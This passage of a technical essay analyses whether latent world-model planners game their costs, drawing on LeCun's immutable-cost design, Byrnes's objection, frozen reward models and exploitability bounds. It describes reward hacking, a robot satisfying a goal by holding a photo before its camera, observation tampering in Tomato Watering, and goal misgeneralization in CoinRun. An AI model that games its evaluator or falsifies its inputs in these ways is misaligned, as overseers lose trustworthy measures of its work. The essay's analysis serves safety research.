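With $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and a perfect predictor, $j$ has to end more than twice as far from the goal as $i$. Random plans often differ that much, but the final candidates rarely do. The low correlation at the end may be partly harmless, since it makes little difference which of several nearly identical plans the robot executes.

Because the ranking uses predicted end states, this experiment can't separate flaws in the distance measure from the predictor's errors. It also can't show gaming, which depends on the distance the planner actually achieves. Another result concerns the measure alone. When Wang and colleagues removed the loss term that spreads out LeWorldModel's embeddings, the highest cost among random plans was only about 0.5% above the lowest, which left the planner nothing to game, and success on Push-T fell to 2%.

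### Perfect prediction, wrong room

Removing the predictor is the cleanest way to test a distance. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran every CEM candidate in a copy of the simulator and encoded the resulting image. The planner could then score each plan by its actual outcome instead of a predicted one, still using LeWorldModel's squared distance.

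They compared this with a distance measured along a graph. To build the graph, they encoded a sample of training images and linked each embedding to its close neighbours. The cost was the length of the shortest path through these links. The two distances can differ, just as two towns on a crumpled road map can touch where the paper folds even though the road between them is long. Each figure below comes from 100 problems and a single run of the planner.

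| Task and steps to the goal | Plain distance, learned predictor | Plain distance, perfect predictor | Graph distance, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 100% |
| Cube, 25 | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T, 25 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Push-T, 100 | 14% | 13% | 36% |

On TwoRoom, perfect prediction didn't help the plain distance. Images there differ only in the agent's position, which the embedding retains, so the cause isn't a neglected feature as in the cube example. You and colleagues mapped one goal in detail. Within 12 pixels of it, embedding distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest route, but over the whole map the correlation was −0.17. Some regions far from the goal had a smaller embedding distance to it than everything around them, and in every failed episode they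 examined with the learned predictor, the agent got trapped in one place.

More searching wouldn't fix this. With the learned predictor, searching four times as many candidates raised plain distance's success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points at the longest range of each task. You et al. also checked whether the graph helped only by penalising predicted states that were unlike the training data, which would have pointed to model exploitation. A version that kept this penalty but measured straight-line distances between the graph's nodes gained up to 14 percentage points over plain distance on TwoRoom, less than 2 on Reacher and nothing on Cube or Push-T.

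Two other papers support this account. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) starts from a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of the three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on distant goals. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested robot manipulation and concluded that planning gets useful guidance only for targets near the point where the predicted rollout stops.

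The trapped agents are probably the closest measured example of specification gaming in a joint-embedding planner. On TwoRoom, success with plain distance was 5 to 8 points lower with the perfect predictor than with the learned one, as one would expect if minimizing embedding distance more accurately made the agent worse at the task. The example is weak, because the drop is small enough to be partly chance and a trapped agent scores well only compared with nearby positions. Reaching the goal would still bring the distance to zero, whereas the boat in CoastRunners scored higher than human players did on average.

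### Replacing plain distance with a trained cost

You et al. list sixteen recent methods for improving LeWorldModel's planning. Twelve retrain the encoder or train a separate cost function, and the others add subgoals or a policy. Several of the trained cost functions estimate how much time or effort remains before the goal, as a value function does.

The resemblance is most explicit in Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, of which LeCun is a co-author. They train the encoder so that negative distance is itself a value function, $V(s,g) = -\lVert \mathrm{enc}(s) - \mathrm{enc}(g)\rVert$, in a task that charges one point for every step spent away from goal $g$. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training tries to shrink the error

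$$x = -1 + \gamma V(s', g) - V(s, g)$$

This is how a critic learns: the target for one state comes from the network's own estimate for the next. Positive errors count for more than negative ones, so the values lean towards the best behaviour in the recordings. (The method is called implicit Q-learning.)

With a distance that can depend on the direction of travel, success rose from 55% to 71% on a wall task with small steps, from 89% to 96% with larger steps, and from 54% to 63% in a maze. With ordinary Euclidean distance, success in the maze was 49%, below the standard planner's 54%. Destrade and colleagues say their learned values are inaccurate, most likely for distant goals, partly because discounting flattens the values. At $\gamma = 0.99$, one step of progress changes the value by 1 next to the goal but by only 0.13 when the goal is 200 steps away.

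*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a cost network to predict the number of steps between two frames of a recording. If frame $j$ comes after frame $i$, the network should output $j - i$. It should give a high cost to pairs from different recordings. A value function trained on complete records of past play learns from much the same information, except that the cost network takes the goal as an input and every step adds the same amount to the target.

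Planning with the trained cost succeeded 100% of the time on TwoRoom, compared with 97.4% for LeWorldModel. The largest gain was on Cube, from 68.0% to 82.2%, but the planner there still used plain distance, and only the encoder had benefited from the new training. On Push-T, planning with the trained cost solved 69% of the problems, while planning with plain distance on the same encoder solved 86%. Yet the trained cost tracked the number of steps between two frames more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.79 for plain distance. Most of its failures came after the agent had touched the block, when success depends on small corrections to position and angle. A trained cost can therefore also be a poor measure of the task, even when it is good at predicting what it was trained on.

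In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) train a cost on the planner's own attempts. They keep the encoder and predictor unchanged and add a small network that adjusts embeddings before the planner compares them. The planner starts close to a goal, where plain distance works. When the planner succeeds, the small network learns to give later frames a lower cost than earlier ones. Failed attempts provide some further comparisons. The starting points then gradually move farther from the goal.

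Success rose from 54% to 98% on DotWall, another task with two rooms and a door, and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze, on 50 problems each. On DotWall problems that began in the opposite room from the goal, it rose from 6 of 25 to 24 of 25. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also mapped the plain cost using rendered images, which excludes prediction errors, and found low costs at places across the wall from the goal. The plain cost is therefore a poor measure of the task, much as it is on TwoRoom.

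This method has more in common with Dreamer and MuZero than the other two methods do. It needs a signal that the agent has reached the goal, which amounts to a sparse reward, and the planner's behaviour determines the data used to train the cost. Training the DotWall cost took 6,121 attempts.

*Time-to-Goal* (2026) also trains a small network on LeWorldModel's embeddings to estimate the time left to reach the goal. All four costs take the goal as an input, so they can be used for many goals without retraining, unlike a standard Dreamer critic, which learns the value of one reward function.

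### The errors that return with a learned evaluator

A fixed cost removed the reward model's error from the earlier bound, and a trained cost puts a similar error back. Write $d^*$ for the cost the designer would ideally want, $d_\psi$ for the trained one and $\varepsilon_{\text{cost}}$ for the largest difference between them on any real embedding. If $L_d$ limits how fast $d_\psi$ can change, then

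$$\big|d_\psi(\hat z_H, z_g) - d^*(z_H, z_g)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{cost}} + L_d\,\lVert \hat z_H - z_H\rVert$$

In a planner that scores only the final state, this error enters once, whereas Dreamer's reward error can add up over many steps.

Plain distance also has this kind of error. The earlier bound left it out only because it treated distance to the goal embedding as the true cost. On TwoRoom the error is clearly large. Training a cost can therefore be worthwhile even though it brings back a learned evaluator, but it changes where the errors occur. A trained cost is likely to be most accurate near its training data and less reliable elsewhere, like MuZero's predictions for unfamiliar actions. CEM could then find end states whose trained cost is far too low.

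Bai and Xiong's rule about pairs from different recordings is meant to prevent such spuriously low costs. When they removed it on Push-T, success with the trained cost fell only from 69.3% to 68.7%, so either the danger was small there or the rule did little against it. Success rates alone can't show which. A better test would be to encode the final images of failed episodes and check their trained cost. If it is low, the planner has gamed its evaluator; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the predictor or the search.

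## Would a correct and unchangeable cost be enough?

A trained cost reintroduces the errors of a learned evaluator. One alternative is a cost that training can't alter, which LeCun's original design includes. Such a cost would keep an agent from drifting towards a worse objective, if somebody can write it correctly to begin with. But even a perfect cost has to score futures that a learned model predicts from sensor observations, and both the predictions and the observations can be wrong.

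### LeCun's two-part cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) outlines an agent that plans with a learned world model and a cost module. The module outputs a single number, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes as the agent's predicted level of discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent. The other, the critic, is a trained network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and the critic to emotions that anticipate an outcome, such as fear.

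In slides for a 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) places a cost at every predicted step. In simplified form, the planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{T} C(\hat z_k), \qquad C(z) = \mathrm{IC}(z) + \mathrm{TC}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{IC}$ is the intrinsic cost and $\mathrm{TC}$ the trainable one. Unlike planners that score only the last predicted state, this one could count a glass that the robot knocks over on the way.

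The design is also closer to MuZero than the joint-embedding planners described so far are. In the slides, the trainable cost is equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning, and a policy learns to imitate the planner's best actions. The hard-wired intrinsic cost is therefore only part of what the planner minimises. Beyond the planning horizon, the agent relies on a learned estimate of the intrinsic cost, which can be wrong even if the intrinsic cost is right.

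Meta AI's article also says that the intrinsic cost covers violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. In later talks, LeCun has called such constraints guardrails. If a guardrail is just one term in a sum, a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose brushing against a person costs a robot 10 and the energy for a detour costs 12. The robot will brush against the person. Making the guardrail a condition that every plan has to satisfy rules out this trade:

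$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{T} C(\hat z_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat z_k) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } k$$

Here $g$ is positive whenever a state breaks the rule. But the planner evaluates $g$ on predicted states, so a plan can satisfy the rule in the model and break it in reality. If the dangerous plans also have low cost, a search over thousands of candidate plans will favour those whose danger the model underestimates.

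### Byrnes's objection

LeCun argues on safety grounds that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift in a bad direction. Byrnes (2023) quotes this passage in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

Byrnes agrees that the design might lead to an AI that is controllable and kind, but only if somebody first solves the hard technical problem of writing an intrinsic cost that would make an agent behave this way. Nobody knows how to do that. One option is to train a network on labelled examples to score how well people are doing, and then freeze it. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so delirious that they thank it again and again. A network that had learned to recognise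 gratitude could give this a very good score, and freezing the network would make the mistake permanent.

One reader of the post suggested training a model on text and video and asking it how a typical person would feel in a situation. Byrnes replied that a model trained to predict the next video frame can do only that. Getting it to rate human feelings would take labelled examples, which leads back to his original problem. Another reader objected that calling the heroin scenario bad requires a contested view of welfare, since the people in it seem to approve of their lives. That may be so, but it makes the cost harder to write, because the designers would have to settle the dispute before freezing the cost.

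Byrnes guesses that the human brain's counterpart to the cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and that only some of these would matter for AI. The right cost may therefore not be enormously complicated, but nobody knows what those lines are.

This objection concerns general autonomous agents. The planners in the earlier sections avoid it because a person picks a goal image for each task, and a cost for pushing a T-shaped block doesn't need to include human welfare. A goal image is sufficient when the final picture contains everything that matters. It can't encode preferences about anything outside the frame or about how the robot gets there.

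### A fixed cost on a changing representation

Another reply to Byrnes concerned the intrinsic cost's input, which in LeCun's design seems to be the world model's latent state rather than raw camera images. As the agent learns, the latent state that represents a given situation changes. The cost of that situation can then change too, so a fixed cost function doesn't keep the cost fixed in the way that matters for safety.

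Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first encodes how close a knife is to somebody's hand, and the second encodes how bright the room is. The intrinsic cost depends only on the first. Now suppose the encoder swaps the two after more training. Distances between embeddings stay the same, and the predictor can be just as accurate once it has adjusted. The intrinsic cost hasn't changed either, but it now penalises bright rooms instead of knives close to hands. Real training would change an embedding more gradually and less neatly, but a loss that depends only on distances doesn't tie a coordinate to its old meaning.

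Distance to a goal image still works as a cost after this change, because the planner can encode the goal again with the new encoder. Other changes can still make it fail, since further training can also alter how strongly each feature affects the distance.

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid the problem by freezing their encoders. An agent that did this permanently would have trouble with anything the encoder had not learned to distinguish. One commenter proposed a compromise in which the "immutable" cost would learn very slowly and the world model would be slowed down too, so that the cost and human overseers could keep up. The commenter thought that the high-level concepts might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. This would make the system easier to oversee but considerably limit what it could learn.

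Byrnes also pointed out that if the cost reads latent states, people have to label those states as good or bad, and the states may partly encode how the AI is thinking about a scene. For example, a person can be physically comfortable and psychologically distressed, and the right label might depend on which of these the AI is representing.

### What happens when researchers freeze the evaluator

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a more modest idea, which is to let an agent's evaluator change only when its current version approves. They applied it to DDQN and TD3, two reinforcement learning methods that learn values from experience without a world model. When the agent receives a reward that its reward model did not expect, it does the following:

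1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the surprising experience and one without.
2. It runs both copies and scores their behaviour with its current reward model and value function.
3. If the copy that trained on the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. Otherwise it keeps it and learns from it.

The method freezes the evaluator only during the second step. Afterwards the evaluator keeps learning from whatever the agent has accepted, so changes are conservative but still possible.

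In four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, ordinary agents exploited a flaw in the reward, while agents with this filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The filter has to start with experience that contains no hacking, and it made no difference without any. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in versions of the environment without the flaw. In the control tasks, random play was enough, because it hardly ever triggers the flaw. Training on the control tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the filter.

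In a separate experiment that is more relevant to LeCun's proposal, Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter, froze the reward model after its initial training, and trained the agent on the frozen model's predictions.

| Task | The flaw | Result with a frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A tile pays +5 but draws the agent away from moving the box up | As good as training on the true reward |
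| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes unwanted rocks pay +10 | As good |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in a small region pays +50 | As good |
| Ant | Hard contact with the ground at speed pays a bonus | As good on average, but one run of ten exploited the frozen model |
| HalfCheetah | Running with the front tip low pays a bonus | As good |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away | True performance collapsed |
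| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Observed reward rose and true performance fell |

Freezing alone was therefore enough in five of the seven tasks. This supports LeCun's argument about drift, because a reward model that kept learning would have learned the bonus. The Ant and Absent Supervisor results show the limits of freezing. In the bad Ant run, the frozen model's predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward stayed low too, so the agent wasn't collecting even the flawed reward and was probably following errors in a reward model trained only with the supervisor present.

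The filter had a related weakness. It became less reliable when Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in the picture from one to ten, a purely visual change. The reward model's predictions for these unfamiliar images were far off. An intrinsic cost that is trained and then frozen would face the same risk whenever the world looks different from its training data.

They also prove a guarantee for the filter. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest error of the reward model and $\varepsilon_Q$ the largest error of the value function, both measured against the intended reward. If the filter scores rollouts of $n$ steps with accurate dynamics, it is certain to reject an experience that lowers the true return by more than

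$$2\left(\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q\right)$$

With their default gridworld settings, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, this threshold is about $31\,\varepsilon_R + 0.4\,\varepsilon_Q$. A reward model that is off by 0.1 per step could allow a loss of about 3 points. They note that the real threshold is probably lower, because errors that affect both copies equally cancel out.

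The guarantee assumes that the evaluator represents the intended goal correctly. Opryshko and colleagues use CoastRunners as an example of how this assumption could fail. If the reward model has already learned to give high scores for hitting targets, the filter will accept a policy that circles the lagoon.

### A correct cost with a wrong model

Bhamidipaty and colleagues assume an exactly correct cost in their definition of exploitability. They hold the reward fixed, so only the learned transition model can cause two policies to be ranked in the wrong order.

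Under their Corollary 1, every pair of a real and a learned transition model is exploitable unless one of the models gives every policy the same return or both models rank all policies identically. The result holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

To see why, picture a policy as a set of dials, one for each action's probability in each state. Suppose that some way of turning the dials raises the real return and lowers the predicted one. Then a slight turn in that direction gives a policy with a higher real return and a lower predicted return than a slight turn the other way. The only way to avoid this is for both returns to rise in the same directions everywhere. Because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the dial settings, if the two agree in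 one small region, they agree everywhere, and the policy rankings are identical.

Part of the theorem is nearly true by definition, since two models that don't rank policies identically are already close to ranking some pair in opposite orders. The theorem also rules out a milder mismatch, in which the learned model rates some policies as equally good when they aren't, but never prefers the worse one. A designer might have hoped to build such a cautious model.

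The title *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* slightly overstates the theorem, because an inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly. In one example, Bhamidipaty and colleagues mix 30% random movement into a three-state model, and it still ranks all the policies they plot correctly. However, a learned model is unlikely to match the true ranking across an entire open set of policies.

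The result still holds if the agent is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or to policies that choose one action nearly all the time. But it guarantees only that a misranked pair of policies exists, not that a search will find the pair or that the loss will be noticeable. Tian and colleagues' measurements on Wall are better evidence on those two points.

The theorem also applies less directly to joint-embedding planners than its title suggests. It covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, but images and robot movements vary continuously. CEM also compares a finite list of action sequences, which contains no open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not settle when exploitation can be avoided on finite sets.

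### Why a wrong model differs from a wrong reward

The definition copies one that Skalse and colleagues proposed for reward hacking in 2022. Theirs holds the environment fixed and compares two reward functions. A policy's return is linear in the rewards (doubling every reward doubles the return) but not in the transition probabilities, because an early transition affects everything that follows. Rewards can also be any number, while probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. Because of these differences, proofs about reward hacking don't automatically carry over to this definition.

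Every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of hacking, but not every case of hacking can be rewritten as exploitation. If a wrong model ranks the worse of two policies higher, one can construct a wrong reward that ranks them the same way in the real environment. But suppose the true reward is given for pressing the left button and a faulty reward for pressing the right one, whatever state the agent is in. The faulty reward leads the agent to press the wrong button. No error about transitions could have misled an agent with the true reward, because its reward doesn't depend on which state it ends up in.

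The contrast between reward functions and transition models is sharper on finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any reward function, there is a different one that is safe to optimise in its place, meaning that it never reverses the original's ranking of two policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this result needs a further condition, which is easy to satisfy. They also showed that the same conditions don't guarantee a safe substitute for a transition model. Their counterexample has three policies, of which one always earns the maximum, one always earns nothing and one falls in between. Every possible transition model ranks these correctly, so no substitute ranks them differently, but there is also nothing to exploit.

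### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since tiny reversals rarely matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker property. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. This lets them calculate how long the horizon can safely be.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, which is also the largest possible return. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. An earlier result by Lobel and Parr limits how much a policy's return can differ between the two models:

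$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

For two policies to be misranked by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models, the errors in their returns have to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. The safe horizon $H$ is the value of $h$ at which $B$ reaches $\varepsilon$:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,\right]$$

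If a model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, then $\delta = 0.01$. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the square root is $\sqrt{0 + 400} = 20$, so $H = (2+20)/2 = 11$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.81+40} \approx 6.39$, so $H \approx 3.7$.

| Misplaced probability $\delta$ | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
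| 1% | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 32.2 |

Making the model ten times more accurate extends the horizon by a factor of only about three. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 333, where a tolerance of 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.000009. That tolerance is strict, since 1 is only 0.3% of the largest possible return. But a model with 1% error could exceed even a generous tolerance, because the formula for $B$ allows the two models to disagree about a policy by up to 77% of the largest possible return.

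This limit is a worst case, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that no formula using $\delta$ alone can give a tighter one by constructing a two-state world that reaches it. In their two plotted examples of exploitable models, with a discount of 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's limits were 8.79 and 8.52. A planner that exceeds the safe horizon loses the guarantee but won't necessarily fail.

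The formula has a more basic problem for joint-embedding planners, because their predictors return a single embedding. Any error, whether a millimetre or a metre, puts all of the probability in the wrong place and makes $\delta$ equal to 1, which shrinks the safe horizon to $1+\varepsilon$. Bounds based on the distance between predicted and real states, like the one Timor and colleagues derived, suit these systems better, though they need assumptions about how fast errors grow.

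Planning a single step ahead, as V-JEPA 2-AC did in its timed tests, isn't automatically safe either. In the theorem, a planner with a horizon of 1 counts only the reward for the present action, so it needs no prediction. But V-JEPA 2-AC scores the predicted next state, so a wrong prediction can lead it to choose a bad action from the first step.

### A regret bound for joint-embedding models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive a bound specifically for planners that minimise distance to a goal embedding. They measure regret, which here is the probability of reaching the goal observation with the best possible plan, minus the probability of reaching it with the planner's own plan. For a plan of $T$ steps, they show that

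$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; 2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{R}$$

$R$ measures how poorly the model captures which observations follow which under the action it handles worst. The constant $c$ is at least 1 and grows when some starting observations are much rarer than some goals. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires cutting $R$ to a quarter of its value.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, while Bhamidipaty and colleagues' $B$ grows roughly with the square of the horizon when the error is small. Most of this difference comes from the units, because a return can add up a reward at every step, while a probability never exceeds 1. As a share of the largest possible return, $B$ also grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

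For more than one step, Cui and colleagues assume that each action leads to exactly one next observation. They also assume that, on average, goals are equally common after every action, and they analyse a training loss with an extra term that they chose to make the theory easier. The first assumption causes trouble in combination with another of their results. An embedding with $k$ dimensions can capture only the $k$ strongest patterns in the table of transitions, and $R$ is at least the sum of the squared strengths of the rest. If each action has exactly one outcome, every distinct next observation contributes a pattern of strength 1. So if an action can lead to $N$ different observations overall, then

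$$R \ge N - k$$

With 1,000 observations and 200 dimensions, $R$ is at least 800, and the bound for a five-step plan is at least 283. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. It becomes useful only when the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are distinct next observations, which defeats the purpose of compressing them. The one-step version doesn't need the assumption and could be informative in a world with noisier transitions.

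Their experiments do show that planning gets worse with distance. DINO-WM solved 64.0% of Push-T problems at a horizon of 25, 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75. Combining features from two depths of the network raised these figures to 74.7%, 33.3% and 14.0%. The decline is consistent with accumulating prediction errors, but a poor distance measure can produce the same pattern. You and colleagues found a similarly steep decline in LeWorldModel on Push-T when they replaced the predictor with a perfect one.

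### Meeting the goal by changing the camera image

Cui and colleagues count a plan as successful when the goal *observation* appears. For an agent that can affect its own sensors, this isn't the same as reaching the goal. Suppose a robot has to clear a table, and its goal image shows the empty table. It could remove the dishes, or it could hold a photograph of the empty table in front of the camera. Write $x$ for the real state of the room and $\mathrm{cam}(x)$ for the image that the camera delivers. The planner minimises

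$$\big\lVert \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{cam}(x)) - z_g \big\rVert$$

but the designer cares about $x$. Freezing the encoder and the distance does nothing about $\mathrm{cam}$. The photograph would bring the cost close to zero in reality as well as in the model, so this would be specification gaming with no optimism gap.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2021) distinguishes between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. Opryshko and colleagues cite it for conditions under which an agent that optimises its current reward function has no incentive to tamper. Similarly, if a planner with a fixed cost judges every future by its current cost, rewriting that cost does not improve a future's score, so the planner has no reason to do it. Covering the camera does improve the score, because the current cost is computed from the camera's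 input.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) had already analysed input tampering by giving four kinds of idealised agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They concluded that only the agent that seeks knowledge would behave as intended. An agent with a fixed goal defined on its observations can satisfy that goal by using the box to rewrite them.

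In the small Tomato Watering environment, the agent's job is to water tomatoes that dry out at random, but stepping on a bucket makes them all look watered. With a frozen reward model, the observed reward climbed well above what actually watering the tomatoes could earn, while true performance fell. Opryshko and colleagues' filter prevented this only when they gave it a model that tracked the tomatoes' real state regardless of the bucket, so they had to supply information that the agent's sensors had lost.

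In Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, the flaw added a bonus to the reward but left the observations alone, so the bonus would not change a frozen reward model's output. A joint-embedding planner has the same protection because it receives no reward to inflate, but it has no similar protection against a false image.

An agent also can't plan a trick unless it can predict the result. If nothing ever blocks the camera in the training recordings, the predictor has no examples from which to learn that holding up a photograph would produce the goal image, so CEM would find this plan only by accident. The risk is greater for robots that carry their own cameras, because ordinary movement changes what they see. If the goal image shows a cup in the centre of the frame, a robot may be able to match it more easily by turning its camera than by moving the cup.

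None of the joint-embedding experiments described here was designed to look for such behaviour, so they provide little evidence either way. A direct test would be to put a printed copy of the goal image within a robot's reach, include recordings of objects covering the camera in the training data, and see which plan the search selects. Attacks in which an outsider alters LeWorldModel's goal image show that manipulated images can distort the cost, but not that a planner would learn to exploit this.

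## Can a planner without a learned reward pursue the wrong goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for touching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. In the test levels, where the coin could be anywhere, the agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

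In training, getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a model-free method that adjusts the policy from real experience without a world model. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and the two learned different wrong goals. Across 950 images, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

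In another task, called keys and chests, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. In the test mazes that ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result over ten training runs with V-MPO, another model-free method. Their agent scored nearly the same when they made the coin invisible, so it probably collected coins mostly by accident. Spreading the coins over the last 20% of the training levels was enough to make the agent find coins anywhere. Their definition of goal misgeneralization is slightly stricter, because it treats an agent that couldn't have achieved the intended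 goal in the new setting as incapable instead.

### Does this happen in Dreamer or MuZero?

There seems to be no published test of whether a Dreamer or MuZero agent goes for the coin or the wall when the two are apart. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports the nearest experiment. MuZero was trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, which include CoinRun, and tested on unseen levels. After 30 million frames of training, its average score was higher than those of the best earlier methods, which had trained for 200 million.

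This shows that MuZero's skills carry over to new levels, but not which goal the agent learned. The test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, and CoinRun puts the coin at the right-hand end by default, so an agent that only runs to the right would get the full reward.

The case for expecting the failure in Dreamer and MuZero is therefore theoretical. In standard CoinRun levels, reward always arrives when the agent is next to both the coin and the wall, so a reward model can predict it perfectly from either. MuZero's latent state doesn't have to contain the coin, because the wall is enough to predict reward, value and policy. DreamerV3 has to reconstruct the image, so its latent state probably includes the coin, but its reward model and critic can still ignore the coin.

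Search could also make the failure less likely. If the reward model happens to learn that touching the coin earns reward, MuZero's search could find a path to a coin in the middle of the level, even if the policy prior favours running right. A PPO agent has no search to correct its policy. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a CoinRun test with moved coins.

### When a better model makes things worse

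*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model and scores the predicted states with a learned reward model. Improving the transition model should reduce failures of competence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The paper uses the older agent PlaNet to illustrate planning towards a learned goal, though it is mainly about model-free training.

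An example from Shah and colleagues shows how bad this can get. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for price, stops and night travel that reproduce a customer's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Both times, she took a non-stop night flight and turned down a cheaper night flight and a daytime flight, each with a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also explain these choices, because the stops decide everything. Now suppose she can choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 3 and one by night at a price of 9:

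| Flight | Score with her true weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Day, price 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

The assistant predicts perfectly what each flight involves, and it books the expensive night flight. If it sometimes confused the two, it would sometimes book the right one by accident.

But more goal misgeneralization doesn't always mean a worse outcome. Suppose a CoinRun agent heads for the wall instead of the coin and reaches it in 40% of levels, and a better model raises this to 95%. The agent's score hardly changes, because getting stuck and reaching the wall both earn nothing. The better model does harm only if reaching the wrong destination is worse than failing to reach it. Shah and colleagues describe a case like this, where an agent had learned to follow a partner through a series of coloured spheres. When the partner visited them in the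 wrong order, the agent kept following it, collected penalties and scored far worse than a random policy.

The argument applies to reward models and also to embedding distances that misrepresent the task, as the TwoRoom results may show.

### CoinRun with a goal image: a thought experiment

Suppose a joint-embedding planner gets a goal image showing the agent beside a coin at the right-hand wall. The designer wants the agent to reach the coin, but in the test level the coin is elsewhere.

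We can model the level as a line from 0 to 10, with the wall at 10. The camera shows the whole level, and the coin sits on a ledge at 4, so the agent can pass underneath without touching it. The planner predicts perfectly. Let $x$ be the agent's final position, and let $w$ be how strongly the encoder represents the coin compared with the agent.

What happens depends on what exactly the encoder stores about the coin. If it stores the coin's place in the level, then

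$$\text{cost} = (x-10)^2 + w^2(4-10)^2$$

The agent can't move the coin, so the second term is the same for every plan and the agent always goes to the wall. If the encoder stores the gap between the agent and the coin, which is about zero in the goal image, then

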